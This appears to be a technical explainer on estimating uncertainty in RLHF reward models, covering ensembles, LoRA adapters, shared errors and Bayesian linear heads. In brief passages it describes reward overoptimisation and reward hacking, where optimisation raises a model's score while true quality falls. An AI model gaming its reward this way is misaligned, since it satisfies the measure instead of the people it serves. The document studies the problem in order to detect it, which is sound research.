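# Uncertainty estimates for learned reward and preference models: ensembles, Langevin sampling and how they scale

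## Reward models and what it means to be uncertain about one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges because training a chatbot takes many more judgements than people could supply. The training procedure that uses it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become an important tool for deploying machine-learning systems, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

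A reward model's score comes with no error bar. A score of 3.2 for a response to a cooking question much like thousands in the training data looks the same as a 3.2 for a response to a legal question in a language the training data barely covers. Uncertainty estimation is meant to distinguish these cases, using little enough compute that a developer can run it on every response.

### How developers train a reward model and use it

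Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) says the labeller may be a person or a carefully prompted language model. It also describes the standard architecture, a decoder-only transformer. This is the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and it processes text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. The reward is the network's output at the final token of the response, and the outputs at earlier tokens go unused.

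To turn two rewards into a prediction about the label, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. A model that gives such probabilities is a preference model, so every reward model implies one.

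Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over the comparisons, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 for a pair the network ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 for one it ranks incorrectly by the same margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation to a messier feedback process, a view that does not require human values to be a single number.

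The formula is much older than language models and was originally used to rank competitors from match results. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item. In one public arena where chatbots compete, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, whereas a response in reward modelling typically appears in only one. N responses therefore come with about N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N. The network therefore has to infer a response's reward from comparisons involving similar responses, and an uncertainty estimate should reflect how far it has to extrapolate.

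The finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n, a language model draws n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model itself so as to raise the expected reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and β sets how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalized. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) places this step after reward learning and notes that the best policy has a closed form, in which each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

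Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its quality. With enough optimisation, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

### The comparisons fix margins, not scores

Adding 10 to a trained reward model's reward for every response to one prompt leaves the margins between those responses unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss also stay the same. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give the general form in *Helping or Herding?*: for any function C(x) of the prompt alone, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well. The standard loss therefore doesn't determine this constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

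The constant does no harm with one model. Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and in the closed form for reinforcement learning the constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. With several models, however, it can distort uncertainty estimates. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Both models give a margin of 2 and a preference probability of 0.88, which is all that comparisons can determine. Yet the standard deviation of the first response's score is about 7, which wrongly suggests that the reward is very uncertain. Taking the lower score as a cautious estimate doesn't help, since it would select the first model every time just because its constant is lower.

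Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss, η · (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))², which pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. In the example, both models would move towards rewards of 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same term and describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often miss. Scores can also be repaired after training by subtracting each model's own score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt, which turns them back into margins. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.

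Preference data do constrain the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward keeps the order of all responses but changes a preference probability of 0.88 to 0.98, which changes the loss. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same best response. That is correct for best-of-n with one model, but the right order is not enough for estimating uncertainty, because the probabilities and the spread between models both depend on the scale.

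Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, scored one answer about who created Superman with ten reward models that shared their training data and settings, and got widely different raw scores. Across four test sets, the variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3 to 14. Their loss is a plain sum over the ten models with no centring term, so offsets could account for part of that variance. They rightly checked the variance of the margins as well, and it was also substantial, so offsets can't be the whole explanation. However, the ten models are linear output layers on one frozen copy of Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, so the experiment doesn't show how far ten separately trained networks would diverge.

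### A distribution over weights

Training returns one set of weights, θ. Many other sets would fit the comparisons about as well and would score new responses differently. Bayesian statistics deals with this by treating θ as unknown. It begins with a prior, p(θ), which is the probability distribution over weights that one assumes before seeing any comparisons. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that weights θ give to the labels D that the labellers actually chose. Under Bradley–Terry it is the product of σ(margin of winner over loser) over all the comparisons, so the training loss is minus the log-likelihood divided by the number of comparisons. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

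p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

Ordinary training looks for one high point of this distribution. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights, for instance, its minimum is the most probable θ under a Gaussian prior. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior instead:

P(A preferred to B | D) = ∫ σ(m(θ)) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/K) · [σ(m(θ₁)) + … + σ(m(θ_K))]

where m(θ) is the margin under weights θ. Nobody can compute the integral for a network with billions of weights. Practical methods replace it with an average over K sets of weights or with some simpler distribution, and they differ in where the weights come from: separate training runs, a Gaussian fitted around one solution, or a sampler that wanders through the posterior.

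The offset problem also arises here. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the likelihood, so only the prior limits how far the posterior spreads in that direction, however many comparisons a developer collects.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability can be near 0.5 because labellers disagree about the pair or because the training data holds too little to settle it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard terms for these: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

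For example, three reward models might score the same pair of responses, A and B, and give margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Model | Margin | Probability that A is preferred | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The entropy H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures, in nats, how unpredictable the label is. It is 0 when the label is certain and log 2, about 0.69, when both labels are equally likely. The three models' average prediction is 0.59. (Averaging the margins first would have given 0.62, because σ is curved.) The total uncertainty about the label is the entropy of this average prediction, 0.68 nats. The models' own entropies average 0.54 nats, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.14 nats is the epistemic part, which comes entirely from disagreement between the models.

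*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. This is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the ensemble approximation used in the example, which is the entropy of the averaged predictions minus the average entropy of each member's prediction.

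If three models all give 0.59, the total is again 0.68 nats, but each model's own entropy is also 0.68, so the epistemic part is zero. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the models disagree. If they do, more comparisons of this sort may well be worth collecting. When they all give 0.59, labellers are probably nearly split, and a developer might as well treat the pair as close to a tie.

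The spread of the margins is a separate quantity. Margins of 6.0, 4.5 and 3.0 have the same standard deviation as those in the table, 1.5, but all three models give A a probability above 0.95 of being preferred, and the epistemic part shrinks to 0.01 nats. The epistemic part is useful for choosing which pairs to label, because that choice depends on doubt about the label. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so the spread is more relevant there: an error of 1.5 matters even when the label is not in doubt.

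The entropy split is also rather crude with only a few models. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N models, the epistemic and aleatoric parts can't vary independently once the aleatoric part falls below log(2)/N, or 0.23 nats for three models. For example, three completely confident models can only be unanimous, with an epistemic part of 0, or split two to one, with an epistemic part of 0.64. Very confident models therefore tend to have a small epistemic share, and having few models biases the epistemic estimate downwards in any case. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the epistemic share fell to about 20% of the total in the largest networks and rose as the ensemble grew. The same arithmetic applies to reward models, but the size of the effect may differ.

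Real preference data contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people labelled each pair, MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). With ties and slight preferences excluded, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, not labelling mistakes. Annotators differed, for example, over how long or how technical an answer should be.

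The same study found that standard reward models gave similar margins on these divisive pairs and on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. The aleatoric figure of 0.54 in the example is therefore only the models' estimate of label noise, and such estimates can be badly off. If every model in an ensemble gives 0.9 on a pair that splits labellers evenly, they are all wrong, but there is no disagreement between them to indicate the error.

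Some researchers treat the reward as noisy and train the network to output a mean and a variance for each response. *RewardUQ* follows the more common convention, in which the reward is a fixed function and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for all the randomness in labellers' choices, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by assumption.

More comparisons reduce epistemic uncertainty about an input only if they bear on that input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input. All the training data are of the first kind, and their labels are coin flips. On the second kind, the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of training data reveals the bit, though a single label of the second kind would. The mutual information stays at log 2, so by the standard measure, all of this uncertainty is epistemic even though more of the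 same data never reduces it. A developer who kept buying comparisons of news summaries to learn which code people prefer would have much the same problem.

Young also proves that when networks fit a fixed dataset perfectly, their disagreement can amount to leftover noise from random initialisation, and that a training setting determines the size of this noise. The theorem covers an idealised training regime, not reward models in particular, but it is still a good reason to check disagreement against actual errors before relying on it.

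### Scoring the probabilities, and what counts as usable

Four standard measures compare predictions with held-out labels. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the labeller preferred. Negative log-likelihood is the training loss computed on held-out data, which is the average −log probability the model gave to the actual label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded as 1 or 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

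If the labeller in the three-model example picks A, the averaged prediction of 0.59 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.53 and a Brier score of 0.17. The three models have negative log-likelihoods of 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, which average 0.64. The negative log-likelihood of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average for the members, so an ensemble may be useful even to someone who ignores its spread.

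*RewardUQ* counts each pair of responses in both orders when it computes ECE, because which response comes first is arbitrary. It also adds measures for upper and lower confidence bounds. With both orders counted, a model that gave 0.5 to every pair would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing between responses. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate is useful.

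Gleave and Irving found this gap in ensembles of language reward models. The ensembles' averaged probabilities matched human labels well. To test epistemic uncertainty alone, they used a reward model trained on the full dataset as the labeller, so they knew the true probability of every label. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether the members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's prediction was further from the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. A user could trust these ensembles' probabilities on the whole but would have little idea which particular predictions were wrong.

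A usable uncertainty estimate has to be higher on the pairs where the reward model's predictions are further off. It also has to grow on unfamiliar inputs, because optimisation moves the language model towards responses unlike the ones labellers saw. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and network size. Accuracy, the usual test, barely distinguished the models, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on the two preference datasets. But two models pretrained with different random seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

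The last requirement is that the storage and training time be practical. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ten full copies of their reward model would take up roughly 90 GB. They instead trained ten output layers on one shared network, which together take up 9.34 GB. The output layers have 20,480 trainable weights in total and took 7 hours to train on four graphics processors, after the 51 hours for the original model. The saving comes from letting the ten models differ only in their last layer. Gleave and Irving had earlier fine-tuned every layer of each ensemble member and still suspected that the members were too similar, because all of them started from one pretrained network.

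## Training an ensemble of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that a developer trains on the same comparisons and then runs on the same response. Where their scores differ, the comparisons have presumably left the reward open, so the spread serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant method for reward models. They are also the easiest to set up, because each member needs little beyond ordinary training:

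1. Start K members from a pretrained network and give each one a random component of its own, usually a new final layer.
2. Train each member on the comparisons, with the centring term in its loss.
3. For a new response, compute all K rewards and take their mean and standard deviation.

In symbols, with r_k for the reward from member k:

r̄(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √[ (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² ]

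The mean r̄ is the reward and u is its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* bounds the reward by r̄ ± β · u, with β = 2 for its ensemble of small heads. The upper bound on the probability that A beats B uses the upper bound on A's reward and the lower bound on B's.

Offsets between members can make such bounds far too wide. Suppose three members give response A rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and response B rewards of 1, 0 and −1. All three margins are 1, so each member gives A a 0.73 probability of winning. But each response's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the bounds on the probability run from 0.05 to 0.99. Centring is only a soft penalty on the training pairs, so it may leave some offset. Comparisons between two responses should therefore use the standard deviation of the K margins instead.

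The members also need separate losses. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the average of the members' rewards. Reward margins of 2, 2 and 2 on a comparison then have the same loss as margins of 6, 2 and −2, even though the member with a margin of −2 ranks the pair incorrectly. Because the comparisons constrain only the average under this loss, the spread is weak evidence about what other plausible reward models would predict.

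### Full networks, adapters or small heads

The most resource-intensive option is to fine-tune K complete networks, which multiplies training time and storage by K. Training a LoRA adapter for each member instead takes much less storage and training memory. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 1.6% of the 4.2 million in W. Scoring a response still takes K passes through the network, because each adapter changes layers throughout it.

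An ensemble of small heads also avoids running a full network for each member. The developer runs one frozen network once per response and passes the vector it computes (the embedding) to K small networks, the heads. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a linear head has 2,048 weights, and a head with two layers of 128 units, the kind *RewardUQ* uses, has about 280,000.

| Study | What each member trains | Members | What makes them differ |
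|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Whole network, 117 million to 1.3 billion weights | 3 to 42 | Random final layer, resampled data |
| Zhai and colleagues | LoRA adapter | 5 | Random adapters, diversity penalty |
| *RewardUQ* | LoRA adapter of rank 16 and a linear head | 8 | Random adapters and heads |
| *RewardUQ* | Two-layer head | 20 | Random heads, penalty for leaving the random start |
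| Banerjee and colleagues | Linear head | 10 | Separate heads |

The drawback of sharing a frozen network is that all the heads can make the same mistake. If the embedding contains no information about whether a citation is real, no head can take that into account, and they will all overrate fake citations. The choice of frozen network therefore matters a great deal, and *RewardUQ* got better results from heads on a network that already had reward-model training.

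Another problem with linear heads is that their loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima for different heads to reach. Heads trained to convergence on the same data make the same predictions about those data. On other data, heads can disagree only in directions that the comparisons don't constrain, or because training stopped early.

### How many members

The standard deviation of scores from a few ensemble members is noisy. If the members' scores were independent Gaussian draws, its typical error would be about 46% of the true value with 3 members, 34% with 5, 23% with 10 and 16% with 20. With three members, then, much of the difference in spread between two responses is due to chance. Ten to twenty members is a sensible range when each takes little compute, and about five is the minimum for the spread to be useful for ranking responses.

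When members split a fixed amount of training data, a larger ensemble also leaves less for each one. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied ensembles of language models that vote on answers to mathematics problems, with 16 sampled answers per problem divided among the members. Diversity kept rising up to eight members. Accuracy improved only slightly from two to four and then levelled off or fell, because each of eight members had only two answers per problem to learn from. These were not reward models, but a developer who splits a fixed set of comparisons between reward models faces the same trade-off.

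### Making the members differ

At a minimum, each member gets a different random seed, which changes the initial weights of the new final layer and usually the order of the data. Many developers also resample the data for each member. Gleave and Irving gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, with equal probability, and kept the weights fixed throughout training, so each member never saw about half of the comparisons. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of language models rather than reward models, draws the weights from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. These weights have the same mean and variance as Gleave and Irving's, but each member misses only 37% of the data. *POETS* found resampling essential for diversity, whereas Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit for their reward models.

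A third method is a penalty that ties each member to its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* adds this term to each head's loss:

(λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖²

where d is the number of weights in the head and λ sets the strength. Suppose that one feature of the embedding is active only for answers in Welsh, and that the training data contain none. The comparisons then exert no pull on the weight for that feature. The usual penalty on large weights would shrink it to zero in every head, and the heads would agree, with no evidence at all, that Welsh makes no difference. Under the anchoring penalty it stays at its random start, say 0.8 in one head and −0.3 in another, so the heads disagree about Welsh answers, as they should. Where the comparisons do carry strong evidence, the ordinary loss outweighs the penalty and brings the heads together. The grid search in *RewardUQ* chose a non-zero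 λ for eight of the ten networks it tried heads on.

With LoRA, the same penalty can make the ensemble members more alike. LoRA usually starts A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and every adapted network begins as the same pretrained network. Pulling the adapters back towards their starting weights therefore pulls all the members towards that network. Only their separate output heads still have different anchors.

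*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds the randomness to the output instead. Its reward model scores partial chains of reasoning, using several heads on a shared network with 8 billion weights. Each trainable head g_k is paired with a random network f_k, and the reward for an embedding z is σ(g_k(z) + λ · f_k(z)). The random network acts as a prior guess. The trainable head can learn to cancel this guess on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs the guess remains and differs from head to head.

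All these methods start from one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained a separate network for each ensemble member, which few developers can afford.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Gleave and Irving ran the first careful test of an ensemble of language reward models, and the results were discouraging. They trained on 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on another 50,719, plus 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to check performance on unfamiliar text. They used networks with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion weights, from the same family as Gopher, a DeepMind language model. On the Reddit test set, single reward models agreed with the labellers 61% to 65% of the time.

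They first tried active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which comparisons people label. At each step the procedure drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and requested a label for the most informative one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three rules with the 417-million-weight model:

- choose the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5;
- choose the pair on which the members' probabilities vary most;
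- pick a member at random and take the item it scores highest (Thompson sampling).

Over five random seeds, none of the rules for choosing comparisons gave significantly better accuracy than choosing them at random. This was surprising, because a similar ensemble method had earlier helped on about three quarters of a set of robot-control tasks and Atari games.

Active learning can fail because the uncertainty estimates are poor, because the selection rule uses them badly, or because all the comparisons are about equally informative. To isolate the first cause, Gleave and Irving used a reward model trained on the full dataset (the oracle) to supply the labels. They measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and compared it with the variance of the members' probabilities. The best rank correlation was 0.36 with 42 members, compared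 with 0.25 with 3. They estimated that disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Larger networks did modestly better.

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would have a correlation well below 1, because the error on any one pair is a single draw and a very uncertain prediction can turn out right by luck. If errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation typically varies between pairs by a factor of two either way, the true standard deviation would have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the squared error. The ensembles' correlation of 0.36 is below that, but it is not as poor as a comparison with 1 suggests. The active-learning result is stronger evidence against the ensembles, because it tests their uncertainty estimates on a task someone might want to use them for.

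The averaged probabilities were already well calibrated, and their calibration improved with more data and larger networks. Gleave and Irving attributed the weak disagreement signal to shared pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning works with so few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained starting point, which also keeps the ensemble members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller networks instead of one large one but did not run that experiment, so their explanation remained a conjecture.

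They also acknowledged the study's limits. It covered a single task, on which random selection may be hard to beat, and it chose from existing pairs of summaries, when the model might have learned more from newly written ones. They did not try other uncertainty methods, and speculated that ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough. That seems doubtful, because with 42 members the sampling error in the standard deviation is already about 11%. Extra members would mostly give a more precise estimate of a spread that left out some of the uncertainty.

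### Errors that all members share

What the spread misses is any error that the members have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out with simple algebra. Write each member's error as c + u_k, where c is shared by all the members and u_k belongs to member k alone. If these parts are independent, then for K members:

variance of the averaged reward's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

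expected disagreement = ((K − 1)/K) · Var(u)

The shared part c appears in the first line but not in the second. If each member's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is shared, the average reward of ten members has an error with a standard deviation of 0.91, while the standard deviation of their scores is only about 0.45. An error bar based on the spread of the scores is therefore about half as long as it should be. Using a thousand members would barely change either figure.

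An ensemble of K members is as accurate as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members, where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. At ρ = 0.8, ten members are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.8, and adding more members cannot raise this above 2.

A developer also cannot estimate c from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error. This leaves the scores unchanged, so determining which version is true requires outside evidence, such as new human labels or answers that someone can check.

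How much diversity does shared pretraining remove? The best measurements come from models that predict the next token. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small character-level models that shared the first part of training and then continued separately on the same data in different orders. They measured disagreement as the amount by which combining the members lowers the loss, and compared it with that of fully independent runs. The fraction lost followed a simple law:

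fraction lost ≈ 0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and models that separate with a tenth of training left lose about 82%. Fine-tuning usually makes up far less than a tenth of a reward model's total training. However, the formula can't hold all the way to the end of training, because it gives models that never separate 14% of the disagreement, and identical models can't disagree.

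LoRA reduced disagreement further. Adapter pairs that branched off after 62.5% of training disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that continued with all their weights free. Combined with the law above, this leaves roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. Raising the adapter rank to half the network's width still recovered less than half of the disagreement between fully trained branches.

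These percentages don't carry over directly to reward models. A reward model learns a new task with a new random output layer, and ensemble members could make similar next-token predictions but rank answers differently. Still, the direction of the effect fits Gleave and Irving's conjecture. It also fits the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues that separate pretraining runs produce more useful ensembles than separate fine-tuning runs.

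Model size has a milder effect on disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, across several families of language models, increasing the number of weights tenfold reduced disagreement among ensemble members by about 17% to 37%. They estimated that the error left after combining the members fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the total error. Larger members may therefore disagree less while their spread becomes somewhat more informative.

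### How far reward models trained alike disagree

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, reported substantial disagreement even among reward models from the same starting point, and Banerjee and colleagues repeated the finding the following year with the same kind of ensemble. Both papers describe ten independently trained reward models. On four parts of RewardBench, a public collection of test comparisons, the variance of the preferred response's reward averaged more than 4, with a median above 3.

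The training procedure makes those numbers hard to interpret. Banerjee and Gopalan first fine-tuned a single copy of Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons, stopping when the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine linear heads to the original one, froze everything else and trained the ten heads together. According to the later paper, this stage lasted half a pass through the data, or 2,060 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The original head had therefore already been trained when the other nine started.

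The nine new heads can't have moved far from their starting weights. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, which adds up to 0.02 over 2,060 steps, and the decaying schedule roughly halves that total. A common default for a layer of this width draws the starting weights from between −0.022 and 0.022. If these heads were initialised similarly, much of their disagreement could be left over from the random start, even in directions where the comparisons provided plenty of information. The variation in their margins doesn't rule this out, because randomly initialised heads would differ in their margins as well as their scores.

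The ensemble predicted preferences reasonably well despite this spread, with an average RewardBench score of 69.4, against 64.2 to 74.7 for the other 2-billion-weight reward models in the comparison. The 25 models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained separately are much stronger evidence that reward models trained alike diverge. Anyone using frozen heads can check for the problem by training them longer and seeing whether the spread on held-out pairs collapses.

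### Attempts to increase diversity

Zhai and colleagues found that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. To make them differ, they stacked the A matrices of all the adapters into one matrix and rewarded a high nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size. With five adapters of rank r, the stacked matrix has rank r if the A matrices are identical and 5r if all their rows are linearly independent. The nuclear norm is a continuous stand-in for the rank, so raising it makes the adapters less alike.

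They tested five-member ensembles on two tasks, summaries with OPT-330M and helpful dialogue with Llama2-7B (both are language models from Meta).

| Network | Single model, fully fine-tuned | LoRA ensemble | LoRA ensemble with diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M, accuracy | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama2-7B, accuracy | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The penalty added one percentage point on one network and nothing on the other. The paper also reports expected calibration errors of 0.48 to 0.52, which are far too high for ordinary calibration errors. The paper appears to group pairs by the labelled winner's margin over the loser. If so, every pair with a positive margin counts as correct, and the measure mostly reflects how large the margins are.

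When a language model was being optimised, the plain ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply early on, while the model's responses were still good, so it barely distinguished them from the over-optimised responses that came later. With the diversity penalty, the uncertainty rose gradually as optimisation went on. A gradual rise is closer to what a developer needs, though this result comes from one comparison between two ensembles.

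Simpler adjustments also make ensemble members more diverse. *POETS* raised the adapter rank from 16 to 256 and found that its language models became steadily more diverse, with the best results at 128 and 256. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) varied the size of the adapters' random starting weights in eight-member ensembles of image classifiers. Larger starting weights made the adapters less correlated. This improved calibration at first, but excessive diversity made both calibration and accuracy worse.

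Bad models also disagree, so more disagreement doesn't necessarily make an ensemble better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty to their language models and got more disagreement at every size, but the individual members became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit to the ensemble. Zhai and colleagues penalise similar weights rather than similar predictions. This may do less harm, but two adapters with very different weights can still compute nearly the same reward. A developer who tries any of these methods should check the members' accuracy and whether disagreement tracks error on held-out labels, not just whether disagreement has increased.

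Building the ensemble from different public networks takes less compute than pretraining each member separately. Afrin and Shihab did this in one of their tests, with five models from three families. The models' scores have different offsets and scales, so each model's scores need standardising on a separate set of responses before they are compared. Some correlation between the models also remains, because models from different developers learn from much the same text and often from similar preference labels.

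## Estimating uncertainty from a single trained model

A developer who can't afford to train several reward models can still estimate uncertainty from one. Some methods fit a distribution around the trained weights and estimate uncertainty from how tightly the comparisons constrain them. Others train the network to output a variance or an interval alongside each reward. Distributions over weights are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, whereas predicted variances mostly reflect disagreement between labellers.

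### One weight and ten comparisons

Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ and gives each response a reward of θz, where z is the number of worked examples in the response. In each of ten comparisons, one response has one worked example and the other has none, so the margin is θ. Labellers prefer the response with the example in seven of the ten. The prior on θ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

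Up to a constant, minus the log of the posterior is

L(θ) = −7 log σ(θ) − 3 log σ(−θ) + θ²/2

This is lowest where 7 − 10σ(θ) = θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.58 and a preference probability of 0.64. The data alone would give 0.70, and the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5. The curvature (second derivative) at that point is

10 · σ(θ) · (1 − σ(θ)) + 1 ≈ 3.3

The Laplace approximation replaces L with the parabola with the same lowest point and the same curvature there. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian with mean 0.58 and variance 1/3.3, so its standard deviation is 0.55. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the approximation is close in this case.

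Each comparison adds σ(1 − σ) to the curvature, which is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and close to zero when one is nearly certain. If labellers had preferred the worked example all ten times, the best weight would be 1.63 with a standard deviation of 0.65, which is larger than for the seven-to-three split. Ten unanimous labels make it clear that the weight is positive but determine its size less precisely.

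The uncertainty matters more for pairs unlike the training data. If two new responses differ by three worked examples, the margin has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.65. Using only the best weight gives a preference probability of 0.85, while averaging over the Gaussian gives about 0.77. For a pair that differs by one example, averaging only lowers the probability from 0.64 to 0.63.

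### The Bayesian linear head

With a real network, z is the embedding, a vector of d numbers from a frozen language model, and the reward is θᵀz. Write uᵢ for the winner's embedding minus the loser's in comparison i, so that the margin is mᵢ = θᵀuᵢ. The prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The one-weight calculation then carries over term by term:

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θᵀuᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

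H = Σ σ(mᵢ) · (1 − σ(mᵢ)) · uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at its lowest point θ̂, and the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Since the reward is linear in the weights, its variance is a quadratic form:

variance of a reward = zᵀH⁻¹z

variance of a margin = uᵀH⁻¹u

*RewardUQ* derives an approximation of the reward variance, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the same approximation in terms of feature differences and margins. As with ensembles, the margin variance is safer for comparing two responses.

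Each comparison adds curvature only in the direction of its own feature difference. In directions where no comparison adds any, the curvature is λ and the variance stays at the prior's 1/λ. The feature for Welsh answers in the earlier example would therefore get a weight of zero and keep its full prior variance, without the anchoring penalty that an ensemble of heads needs.

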